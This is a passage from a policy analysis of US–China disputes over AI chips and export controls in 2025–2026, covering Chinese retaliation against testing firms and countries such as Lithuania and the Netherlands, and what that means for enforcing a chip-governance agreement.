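The first was a set of sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) traces the case to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI work. Prosecutors continued the case during the truce, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Nine months later, the government sanctioned a company Ding had founded, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The Treasury sanctions office (OFAC)'s *Protecting American Intellectual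 Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows that the penalties against the funds include freezing their property and cutting them off from American banks.

This case shows that a government can penalize a proven violation even during a truce. But an American law requires sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets, so officials had less freedom to do nothing. They also sanctioned a start-up and some investors, which are much easier targets than Alibaba.

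The US government also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. These agencies were probably never a large market for DeepSeek or the others, so the order is unlikely to have cost the companies much. China's commerce ministry objected to both steps and promised to take "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) also reported strong opposition from Beijing.

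Fear of retaliation is one possible reason the six companies escaped heavier penalties. Another may be that the case against them is weaker than a criminal conviction as a basis for sanctions, since the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique and accuse the companies of breaking American firms' terms of use. Further measures could also follow. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

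### The chip rules of May and November 2026

The promise to avoid major new export controls, if there was one, lasted a few months at most. In May 2026, the month of Trump's visit to Beijing, Washington moved against a loophole involving Chinese companies' overseas units, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Chinese company might otherwise get chips it can't import by having a foreign subsidiary buy them. Asked in early June about American efforts to close chip "loopholes", China's commerce ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), but it did not threaten any particular response.

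Chinese companies could still legally rent time on Nvidia's most powerful chips in Thai or Malaysian data centres. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, is suspected of selling them this access. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting such rentals.

The first main part of the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs the licence if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,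 such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This is roughly 750 H200s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. The limit also applies to data centres that work together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips across linked buildings.

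The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence to start selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days from 19 November to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider each application separately, with no stated presumption that they will refuse.

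The second main part requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if exporters file reports. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Most of these threats would have little effect on China, which already faces such licence requirements. They seem aimed at the countries through which chips might reach it, most of which have far less power to retaliate.

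Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere, and formally repeal an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have set chip limits for most of the world.

### China's threat and what followed

Beijing responded more sharply than it had in June. On 17 November the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China "will take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The commerce ministry also asked for talks.

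The United States did not withdraw the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls or rare earths, according to AsiaOne. Five days later, China extended its suspension of mineral curbs until 27 January. A researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the extension "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Other analysts pointed out that the new date roughly matches the timing of the truce, according to Alaska Native News, so the extension may have been meant mainly to keep the talks going.

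By early December, China did not appear to have announced any countermeasure aimed specifically at the November rule, though it had unveiled measures against other American curbs earlier in the year, as reported in China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). It could be retaliating quietly by slowing export licences, which would take months to show up in trade figures.

It is too early to conclude that the threat was a bluff. The 90 days for existing data centres end on 17 February 2027, while the truce expires on 10 January and the mineral suspension on 27 January. When Beijing next decides whether to renew its concessions, Chinese companies may therefore still be renting most of the chips they used in October. If Beijing wants to punish the United States for the rule, waiting until January would harm China less than breaking the truce in November, and would give it something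 to bargain with in the meantime.

### What changed between the two periods?

A political scandal explains part of the change. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied against the controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the November rule, over a relationship with a woman US officials suspect is a Chinese spy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the May rule and the October sanctions came before he resigned, so the US had already begun to act against Chinese companies.

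Pressure from Congress was also growing. Lawmakers in both parties wanted tougher action on China, and after the midterm elections the administration could expect close scrutiny of its chip policy. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Republican chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a sign that America was serious about closing loopholes. In the earlier model, such pressure raises $B$, because a president who ignores a violation suffers politically at home.

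The officials writing the rules had also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau normally writes such rules itself, and its head had reportedly delayed the earlier technology curbs. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the extension of the truce in September. Officials with a stake in preserving the truce may have judged that China would tolerate the rule, although nobody has said so publicly.

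They had some reason to think so, since China was benefiting from the truce. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had gained "additional strategic space", including on Taiwan and technology. A government in that position has more to lose by retaliating, which lowers $r$. China's ability to do harm had not fallen by nearly as much, since American imports of rare earths were still far below their earlier level. The harder American line therefore can't have come mainly from a loss of Chinese leverage. Domestic pressure and Beijing's preference for continuing talks probably explain more of it, at least in November. The reasons for the May rule are less clear.

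### Is closing a loophole easier than punishing a state?

| American measure | Aimed at | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspended after China retaliated |
| Salt Typhoon sanctions | China's Ministry of State Security | Reportedly halted |
| Curbs on telecoms, routers, data centre equipment and vehicles | Mostly Chinese companies, some of them state-owned | Reportedly shelved in early 2026 |
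| Rule on overseas units, May 2026 | Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | China protested |
| Trade secret sanctions, October 2026 | A start-up, an investment firm and its affiliates | In force; China protested |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Foreign data centres with Chinese customers | In force; China threatened countermeasures |

Sanctions on China's intelligence ministry, the only measure here that would have named part of the Chinese government, were never imposed. They would probably also have done the least economic damage, because an intelligence ministry has little need for American banks or customers. The November rule could set back a Chinese AI company by months by cutting off its access to thousands of rented chips. If officials had worried only about economic damage to China, that rule should have made them more nervous than the sanctions. Perhaps they expected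 Beijing to see sanctions on a ministry as an insult that it had to answer. Closing a loophole lets both governments treat the matter as a technical dispute about export licences.

But the Affiliates Rule also closed a loophole, and within ten days it provoked China's harshest export controls of the dispute. It reached thousands of companies across many industries, whereas the November rule applies mainly to large-scale AI computing. It also came during an open trade war, when China had less of a truce to protect. So a narrow rule aimed at private companies may be fairly safe in calm periods, but describing a measure as a technical fix doesn't protect it from retaliation.

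A government that found doctored chips could try the same approach by tightening licences for the data centres involved, or requiring extra checks on their suppliers, without formally accusing the state behind the tampering. A cabinet worried about retaliation would be more likely to agree to this, but it would be a weak deterrent. A Chinese company that trained a model on rented chips before November keeps the model, and the rule only makes it harder to train the next one. This is less than restoration, which Iklé thought too weak to deter.

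## How does China punish firms, including those that inspect and test?

Governments that want to control chips depend on private companies: chip makers to turn some customers away, data centres to screen theirs, and laboratories to examine the hardware. Chinese blacklisting could do a lot of damage to a laboratory, though it could not shut down the US Commerce Department. Since 2020 China has passed a set of laws for punishing foreign companies, and in 2025 and 2026 it used them against several whose work resembles what a chip inspectorate would need.

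### The legal tools

The list below gives China's main tools in the order it adopted them. The details come mostly from the *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and from two law firms' guides, Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) and Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

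| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Possible measures | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, September 2020 | Endangering China's interests, or cutting off a Chinese company against normal market principles and seriously harming it | A committee of central departments, run from the commerce ministry | Bans on trade, investment and entry; fines | Correct the conduct by a deadline, if the committee set one, or apply for removal |
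| Blocking rules, January 2021 | A foreign law that China thinks reaches unjustifiably beyond its own borders | Commerce ministry | Orders not to comply; lawsuits by Chinese companies that someone's compliance has harmed | No list to leave; exemption or withdrawal of the order |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Foreign measures that China regards as interference in its internal affairs | Departments of the State Council, China's cabinet | Visa bans, asset freezes, bans on dealings | Departments can lift measures, but there is no appeal |
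| Regulations implementing that law, March 2025 | Also foreign measures that harm China's security or development interests | The same departments | Adds bans on data transfers and on leaving China, and seizure of intellectual property | Apply after correcting the conduct |
| Decree 834 on supply chains, April 2026 | Conduct that harms or threatens Chinese supply chains | Several agencies together | Investigations, trade and investment restrictions, travel bans | No detailed guidance when the decree took effect |
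| Decree 835 on foreign jurisdiction, April 2026 | Promoting or helping to carry out a foreign measure that China judges improper | The State Council's legal department identifies the measure; other departments list the firms | A "Malicious Entity List" with asset freezes, fines and bans on trade and data; possible prosecution | Exemptions from some orders; Reed Smith describes no procedure for leaving the list |

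The committee in charge of the Unreliable Entity List normally investigates a company and lets it defend itself, but it can skip the investigation if it considers the facts clear. It made its first listings in February 2023. Morgan Lewis counts three in 2024 and 67 in 2025.

China first used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law mainly against foreign interference in its internal affairs, such as in disputes over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, according to *From Legislation to Action* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The March 2025 regulations made the law easier to use in a dispute over technology. They also let officials punish organisations that don't carry out a countermeasure, for example by barring them from government contracts, according to Mondaq's *The State Council Issued the Provisions*.

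Much of the 2026 decrees' content is not new, but Morgan Lewis identifies a few new parts, two of which matter for chips. Decree 834 restricts foreign organisations in China from investigating supply chains or collecting information about them, which would include tracing how a banned chip reached a Chinese data centre. Decree 835 applies to those who "promote" a foreign measure, which could include lobbying for it. Officials can extend its penalties to any organisation that a listed company controls or helped to set up.

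The written procedures for getting off a list seem to matter less than trade talks. In March 2025 China listed several American companies and barred another, Illumina, which it had listed in February, from exporting gene-sequencing machines to China. It removed those measures that November. Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) attributes the removal to the consensus that negotiators had reached in Kuala Lumpur and does not mention any change in the companies' conduct. China also suspended its April 2025 measures against 11 other American companies at that time, for a year. It has since extended the suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). A listed company's best hope may therefore be concessions by its own government, which gives the company a reason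 to lobby for them.

### TechInsights and the Huawei teardowns

TechInsights is a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In 2024 it helped reveal that TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite American sanctions. TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. An inspectorate would need quite similar work done, since somebody has to open a suspect device and work out what its owner has done to it.

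On 9 October 2025, the day it announced a package of rare-earth controls, China put TechInsights and its branches on the Unreliable Entity List, along with thirteen other foreign organisations, most of them in defence, aerospace or anti-drone technology. The listing bans them from trading with China or making new investments there. It also forbids anyone in China to deal with them, particularly by passing them data or sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025).

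MOFCOM gave three reasons for the group as a whole: military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China", and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It didn't say which reason applied to whom, but the last one fits TechInsights best.

The listing did not stop TechInsights' teardowns, and it doesn't seem to have deterred other firms from doing them. Two months later TechInsights published an analysis of a new Huawei phone's processor, calling it the most advanced chip yet made in China (Bloomberg Government, *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). In March it published a more detailed study of the chip's manufacture, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026). By June another research firm, SemiAnalysis, had its own teardown laboratory and was studying the same chip (STEEL Team, Ahmad and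 Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026).

That is encouraging, but TechInsights can buy a phone and open it in Canada. A governed chip suspected of having been tampered with would be in a Chinese data centre, whose staff may not legally give TechInsights even a photograph. The listing may also have had more effect inside China. Chen Jia, an independent analyst quoted in World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates*, expected the listing to alarm Chinese technology consultancies and reviewers.

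### Auditors, a laboratory and factory inspectors

In August 2026 China went further and punished organisations for helping the American government check on Chinese companies. Two disputes led up to this. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, had been restricting Chinese products and services, including drones, routers and testing laboratories. Then on 31 July, the day after senior trade officials from the two countries spoke by video, the US Department of Homeland Security added 43 Chinese companies to a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which blocks imports suspected of involving forced labour.

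China responded on 5 August by banning everyone in China from dealing with six American organisations that it accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) names them as Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, Altana Technologies, the Responsible Business Alliance, Verité and Human Rights in China. The last is an advocacy group, but the others mostly supply evidence. Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir can test where cotton was grown, and Altana maps supply chains. The consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), said Beijing had never before sanctioned firms that help enforce the forced-labour law.

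The Responsible Business Alliance is probably the most important of the six. The coalition's code of conduct and audits underlie "a remarkable share of global supply chain due diligence", and EU rules increasingly rely on such audits, according to Steptoe's *Auditing the Auditors*. A European company that used the alliance to check its Chinese suppliers may now need another way to comply with European law, even though the dispute did not involve Europe.

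China put a seventh organisation, the Arizona company Compliance Testing LLC, on the list for having "assisted and supported" the FCC, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026). Some Chinese reports say "companies", but the decree covers only this one. The listing is the nearest precedent for punishing a private laboratory that tests chips for a government. Beijing could make the same accusation against the American laboratories that must test H200 chips bound for China.

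China also stopped American certification bodies from carrying out follow-up factory inspections under its compulsory certification scheme, which covers 106 types of product, according to Xinhua's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies* (2026). These inspections check that factories still make the goods to the certified standard. The scheme is China's own, so China broke no promise by changing who may inspect. The suspension looks like a matching response to American restrictions on Chinese laboratories, which China had complained about. It took effect the day China announced it, which shows how quickly access can end.

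### Micron and Nvidia

China can also hurt a chip maker without putting it on any list. In May 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced that Micron's memory chips had failed a security review, without publishing technical details, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron warned investors that a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to Chinese data centres because that business had never recovered from the ban.

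Nvidia had more to lose, with yearly sales of $17 billion in China. China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against it in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls. The case concerned conditions the regulator had set when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Chinese antitrust fines can reach 10% of a year's sales, which would be $1.7 billion if the regulator counted only Nvidia's sales in China and about $13 billion if it counted worldwide sales.

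The antitrust case may have ended with the Busan truce. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) reports a White House announcement that China would drop its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. The report doesn't name the companies, but Nvidia is probably one of them. The truce also covered the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker. An investigation is convenient for bargaining because the regulator can speed it up, slow it down or drop it without changing any law.

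A third case bears more directly on governed chips. On 31 July 2025, just over two weeks after Washington had promised to license the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials still discouraged purchases of the H20. Nvidia estimated that losing H20 sales would cost it $15 billion.

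A chip with a guarantee processor would report on its own use and could be set to block some uses. Beijing could accept such a chip under an agreement it had helped write, particularly if its own engineers had inspected the design. If Washington instead required the processor as a condition of sale, the Cyberspace Administration could repeat its 2025 accusation, this time citing an actual feature of the chip.

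### Obeying one law by breaking another

Suppose the United States blacklists a Chinese data centre company for tampering, and American law then requires a cooling equipment supplier with a subsidiary in Shanghai to stop serving it. If the supplier continues, it risks fines or losing its own access to American technology. But Morgan Lewis considers cutting off a Chinese customer to obey a foreign government the riskiest thing a foreign company can now do in China, since ending one contract could lead to a supply-chain investigation, a place on two or three lists, and a lawsuit from the customer.

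A claim under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in the Nanjing Maritime Court ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million). China's Supreme People's Court later added the case to its case database. Morgan Lewis also warns that Chinese officials might object to a company policy of following foreign sanctions worldwide, even before the company has dropped any customers.

Some companies already face explicitly conflicting demands from China and the United States. On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry ordered Chinese citizens and organisations not to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The order generally covers a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary, and a subsidiary that obeys it may expose its parent to American penalties.

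Companies can reduce the danger of being punished. Decree 835 allows exemptions in special circumstances, and officials are supposed to warn a company and let it correct itself before issuing a formal order. A supplier might also let a contract expire and give a commercial reason for not renewing it. But if enough suppliers wait for their contracts to expire, the penalty takes effect slowly, and the blacklisted company has more time to build up stocks.

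### How restrained has China been?

The commerce ministry called its August measures "generally restrained" and threatened more if Washington added new restrictions (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)). There is a good case that the measures were restrained. Many of the foreign companies China has listed are arms makers that sell little or nothing there. When it banned exports to a group of mostly defence-related American companies in June 2026, George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told the Butler Eagle that the effect would be "quite symbolic". China also lifted or suspended many of its 2025 measures once it had a truce to protect, and it has not taken over foreign companies on nearly the scale that Russia has since 2022.

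China has been less lenient with organisations that gather evidence. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the concessions China renewed in November 2026 covered tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities, and the 11 companies from April 2025. Neither group includes TechInsights or the organisations punished in August. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce's addition to Unreliable Entity List including Exelis and TechInsights* records the October 2025 listing as still in force.

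This may just reflect what Washington asked for, since American negotiators had far more interest in freeing American exporters than in helping a Canadian research firm. But China also loses very little by keeping a laboratory on a list. Stopping magnet exports deprives Chinese companies of sales, and blocking Nvidia deprives them of chips, whereas banning Compliance Testing LLC mainly hurts that firm. An enforcing state should therefore take a threat to blacklist its testers seriously, even if it might reasonably doubt a threat to stop all magnet exports.

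### Could an inspectorate still hire private laboratories?

It probably could, but perhaps not the ones it would most like to have. Imagine a large testing group that earns $300 million a year in China. An inspectorate offers it a contract worth $20 million a year, and the group thinks that accepting would bring a 5% chance each year of a listing that closes its Chinese business for three years. The expected loss is 0.05 × 3 × $300 million, or $45 million, so the group turns the contract down. A specialist laboratory that earns only $10 million a year in China would expect to lose $1.5 million and should accept. (These numbers are invented, and they compare revenue, not profit.)

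The inspectorate would therefore tend to be left with small specialists that do little business in China. They may be good at opening a suspect chip, as TechInsights is, but they are less suited to sending people to dozens of data centres at short notice, which takes a large staff, local offices and Chinese speakers. Staff who travel to China could also be banned from leaving under the 2025 regulations.

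An inspectorate could employ its own inspectors and give them diplomatic protection, as the IAEA does. It could send samples to government laboratories, which don't need Chinese customers. It could also promise to compensate private firms for lost business, or spread the work among laboratories in many countries so that China would have to retaliate against all of them. Each measure would probably cost little compared with the price of the chips.

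The risk to inspectors depends largely on whether China has joined the agreement. The ministry said that its May 2026 blocking order did not affect China's international obligations. Inspectors working under a treaty that China had signed could appeal to the same principle, but a laboratory checking chips for the Commerce Department could not. Even under a treaty, the protection would be weakest when inspectors most needed it, because a government they had just caught breaking the rules would have a strong motive to accuse them of working for a foreign power.

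In the earlier model, this kind of retaliation lowers the chance of detection, $d$, as well as the chance of punishment, $q$. Suppose governments are no more afraid to punish tampering than before, so $q$ stays at 40%, but the threat of blacklisting drives away enough laboratories that $d$ falls from 80% to 50%. With the invented numbers used earlier, the expected penalty drops from 32 to 20, which is less than the violator's gain of 30, so tampering becomes worthwhile.

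## What happens to smaller states that act first?

China can pressure a country much as it can a company. Lithuania, which has fewer than three million people, moved closer to Taiwan in 2021 than other European Union members had and is still dealing with the consequences. It defied Beijing before its allies were ready to, as a small state might if it found doctored chips, although Lithuania wasn't enforcing an agreement. The Netherlands and Japan have since had disputes with China, the Netherlands over a chip maker and Japan over remarks about Taiwan.

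### The office in Vilnius

Taiwan has representative offices instead of embassies in more than 20 European countries. In July 2021 Lithuania agreed to a "Taiwanese Representative Office", which opened that November. It is the only one in Europe with "Taiwanese" in its name, according to Asia Society's *Resilience & Resolve*, a case study of the dispute. The others use the name of Taiwan's capital, Taipei, because China claims Taiwan as a province and objects to anything that implies statehood.

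Lithuanian companies had felt pressure for months by then. China's ambassador wrote to several large ones, including the operator of the country's only seaport, urging them to get the government to change course. Food exporters had trouble obtaining Chinese permits. In September about a dozen companies received nearly identical letters from their Chinese suppliers warning of delays, which strongly suggests that someone had told the suppliers what to write.

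Within days of the opening, China downgraded diplomatic relations. On 1 December Lithuania disappeared from China's customs system, which kept Lithuanian goods out. The Taiwanese defence institute INDSR reports that it reappeared on 7 December, and China.Table's *Lithuania once again disappeared from the customs system* (2021) reports that it disappeared again the next day. Chinese officials blamed "technical reasons". During the first gap, Global Times' *GT Investigates* (2021) denied that China had removed Lithuanian goods from its customs list, but reported that firms were considering halting imports from Lithuania to avoid the risk.

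China also put pressure on companies elsewhere in Europe. It warned the German car-parts makers Continental and Hella to stop using Lithuanian components or risk losing the Chinese market. EU investigators confirmed that Chinese ports were blocking goods with Lithuanian parts. China Observers cites a Lithuanian report that a French company buying clothes from a Lithuanian tailoring firm received a similar warning. According to Asia Society, China had never before extended its economic coercion to companies in third countries.

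### What did it cost?

The near-total block on trade was short. The OECD's *Trade Impacts of Economic Coercion* (2024) reports that Lithuanian exports to China fell to 10% of their 2019 monthly average in December 2021 and to 0.17% in January 2022, then recovered to between 22% and 31% of that average during 2022. In 2023 they were about $134 million, still 72% less than in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU suspends WTO dispute with China over alleged economic coercion of Lithuania*.

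Lithuania's economy suffered little, because China had bought only about 1% of the country's exports. In January 2022 the central bank estimated that a complete halt in exports to China would lower economic growth by 0.1 percentage points that year and 0.2 the next (LRT, 2022). The halt was not complete, so the real loss was probably smaller. Exporters also found other buyers. Sales to nine other economies in Asia and the Pacific grew by nearly 80% between 2020 and 2022, mostly in the wheat, wood, furniture and lasers that Lithuania had been sending to China, though high wheat prices in 2022 probably account for some of that growth. *Lithuania's trade dependencies*, a later OECD paper by Kowalski and Bates, likewise attributes the limited damage to low dependence on China and a wide range of export markets.

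The losses were much heavier for a few industries. Before the dispute, China bought nearly 30% of the lasers Lithuania exported to manufacturers, and European and American rivals gained much of that business. South Korea helped offset the loss by increasing its purchases of Lithuanian lasers from almost $6 million in 2020 to about $14 million in 2022. Food exports to China had already fallen from over $100 million in 2020 to under $20 million in 2021.

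The threat to supply chains could have done more harm than the lost exports. A German company that buys €5 million of parts a year in Lithuania and sells €500 million of goods in China, for example, would readily replace its Lithuanian supplier if it believed the threat. Other companies may avoid building factories in Lithuania. The central bank's preliminary estimate was that lost investment could cut growth by up to 0.5 percentage points in 2022 and 1.3 points in 2023, at least five times the direct effect of losing the Chinese market. CEIAS's *Trade weaponization vulnerabilities in the Baltic exports to China* calls this indirect weaponisation because China was exploiting ties that ran through other countries and that bilateral trade figures don't show.

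The supply-chain pressure was the more dangerous part of the campaign, but there is no good measure of the damage it did. Germany's foreign minister said in April 2022 that no German company had given in and left Lithuania. That was only months into the dispute, and the statement didn't cover companies that quietly stopped ordering or never invested. A former Lithuanian official thought the country's reputation with investors had suffered. The OECD left the effects on other countries' supply chains for later research.

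The pressure on German firms also hurt China, because it made the EU much more willing to help Lithuania. Some EU governments had at first seen the dispute as a needless provocation by a country with little to lose. Once Chinese ports were blocking German goods, Lithuania could argue that the whole single market was under attack.

### Unused loans and an unfinished case

Taiwan bought rum and milk that Chinese customs had blocked, and announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme. The US Export-Import Bank offered $600 million in credit, of which companies had used less than $1 million by February 2024. Companies used under 3% of the €130 million that Lithuania set aside for loans. Their main problem was lost customers, which loans couldn't replace. The offers may still have reassured investors that Lithuania had powerful friends.

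The EU also took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 2022, in case DS610. Lithuanian officials had to rely on screenshots of the customs system and WeChat messages from Chinese officials as evidence, because Beijing had published no order. From February, China formally banned alcohol, beef, dairy products, logs and peat from Lithuania, citing health rules, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS610*. The EU could challenge these written bans, but the wider embargo remained unwritten. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) supported part of the EU's argument. Its *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary* said the panel could treat the unwritten embargo as a single measure if the evidence showed that China had decided to impose one.

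The WTO panel never ruled on China's trade restrictions on Lithuania. In January 2024 the EU asked it to suspend its work, and a spokesperson cited "technical reasons" related to the written submissions, according to LRT's *EU suspends WTO dispute against China's trade restrictions on Lithuania* (2024). A panel loses its authority if suspended for more than 12 months, so this one resumed on 24 January 2025 and stopped again three days later. LRT's *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case over China's trade* (2025) reported that the Commission's lawyers were still finding it hard to prove that China had imposed the restrictions.

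The EU terminated the case rather than let it lapse. In a notice that the WTO circulated on 1 December 2025, the EU said that its "key objectives" had been met and trade had resumed (Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, quotes the text). Lithuania did not object, but its foreign ministry pointed out that China was still restricting five categories of Lithuanian exports, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The EU's reason was partly true, since most of the pressure had eased by late 2023. But difficulty in proving the case would also explain why the EU twice asked the panel to stop.

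Australia did better than Lithuania at the WTO when it challenged Chinese duties on its barley and wine. Asia Society thinks the prospect of losing encouraged Beijing to settle. Those duties were formal measures, whereas the embargo on Lithuania looked like a computer fault. If China retaliated against a chip penalty by slowing paperwork, the state that imposed the penalty would be in Lithuania's weaker position.

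The ministry also mentioned the sanctions China imposed on two Lithuanian banks in August 2025, after the EU sanctioned two regional Chinese banks. One of the Lithuanian banks, Urbo Bankas, said it had no business in China and expected no effect, according to LRT (2025). The damage was therefore slight, but the sanctions are a bad sign for small members of any group that enforces a chip agreement, because China responded to a decision by the whole EU by retaliating against banks in one of the EU's smallest members.

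### Second thoughts

A 2024 Asia Society study praised Lithuania for refusing to back down and advised other governments to do the same. Two years later, Lithuania was trying to undo the part of its decision that had most offended Beijing. "I believe that Lithuania really jumped in front of the train and lost," Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė said in a February 2026 interview, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania jumped in front of train over Taiwanese office and lost* (2026). She complained that Lithuania had acted without first coordinating with the EU and the United States. China's foreign ministry replied that it was open to dialogue and that Lithuania should "correct its mistake as soon as possible", according to LRT's *China signals readiness for dialogue* (2026).

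In June Lithuania agreed to let China open a lower-level diplomatic mission. In September Lithuanian diplomats handed Taiwan an informal document asking it to rename its office in Vilnius within a week. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (2026) reports that they offered an investment agreement, talks on double taxation and perhaps a special envoy in return. Taiwan said in November that it had no plans to change the name. By then Lithuania had a new prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius. He and the president have said that Lithuania could act alone if Taiwan refuses. Daily Baltic's *Taiwan says revoking Vilnius office status would halt joint projects* (2026) reports that the head of the office gave that warning on 2 December.

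It is unclear whether the coercion eventually worked. The president's adviser Asta Skaisgirytė denies that Lithuania is acting on Chinese demands and says it is correcting its own mistake (Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name* (2026)). Trade losses don't explain the timing well, since they were worst in 2022, when the government held firm. Voters have since replaced that government. Taiwanese investment has grown but remains modest, and Ruginienė said in March that the office had brought "exactly zero benefit from Taiwan". Lithuania will also chair the Council of the EU from January 2027 and wants working relations with Beijing by then.

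Even so, Lithuania probably wouldn't be asking for a new name if China had accepted the old one. China could withhold normal diplomatic relations for years with almost no harm to itself, and wait for a Lithuanian government that cared more about restoring them. A blacklisting or a frozen embassy is easier to sustain than a ban on magnet exports. Lithuania did resist in 2022, but it was too early then to know the outcome.

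### Nexperia and Japan

The Dutch government gave way much sooner. At the end of September 2025, fearing that technology and production would leave Europe, it used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips rather than AI processors, but cars contain hundreds of them, and the company sent most of those it made in Europe to China for packaging. Carmakers on several continents warned of stoppages or cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after the Busan truce and after China had begun to allow chip exports again.

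The Netherlands has strong leverage through ASML's lithography machines, but that didn't prevent the retaliation. Threatening to withhold the machines would have started a far larger dispute, involving Washington, over a company that makes transistors for cars. The factories at risk were also mostly in Germany, Japan and elsewhere, so the Dutch government faced pressure from friendly countries as well as from China. Lithuania had been in a similar position four years earlier because of the threats to Continental and Hella.

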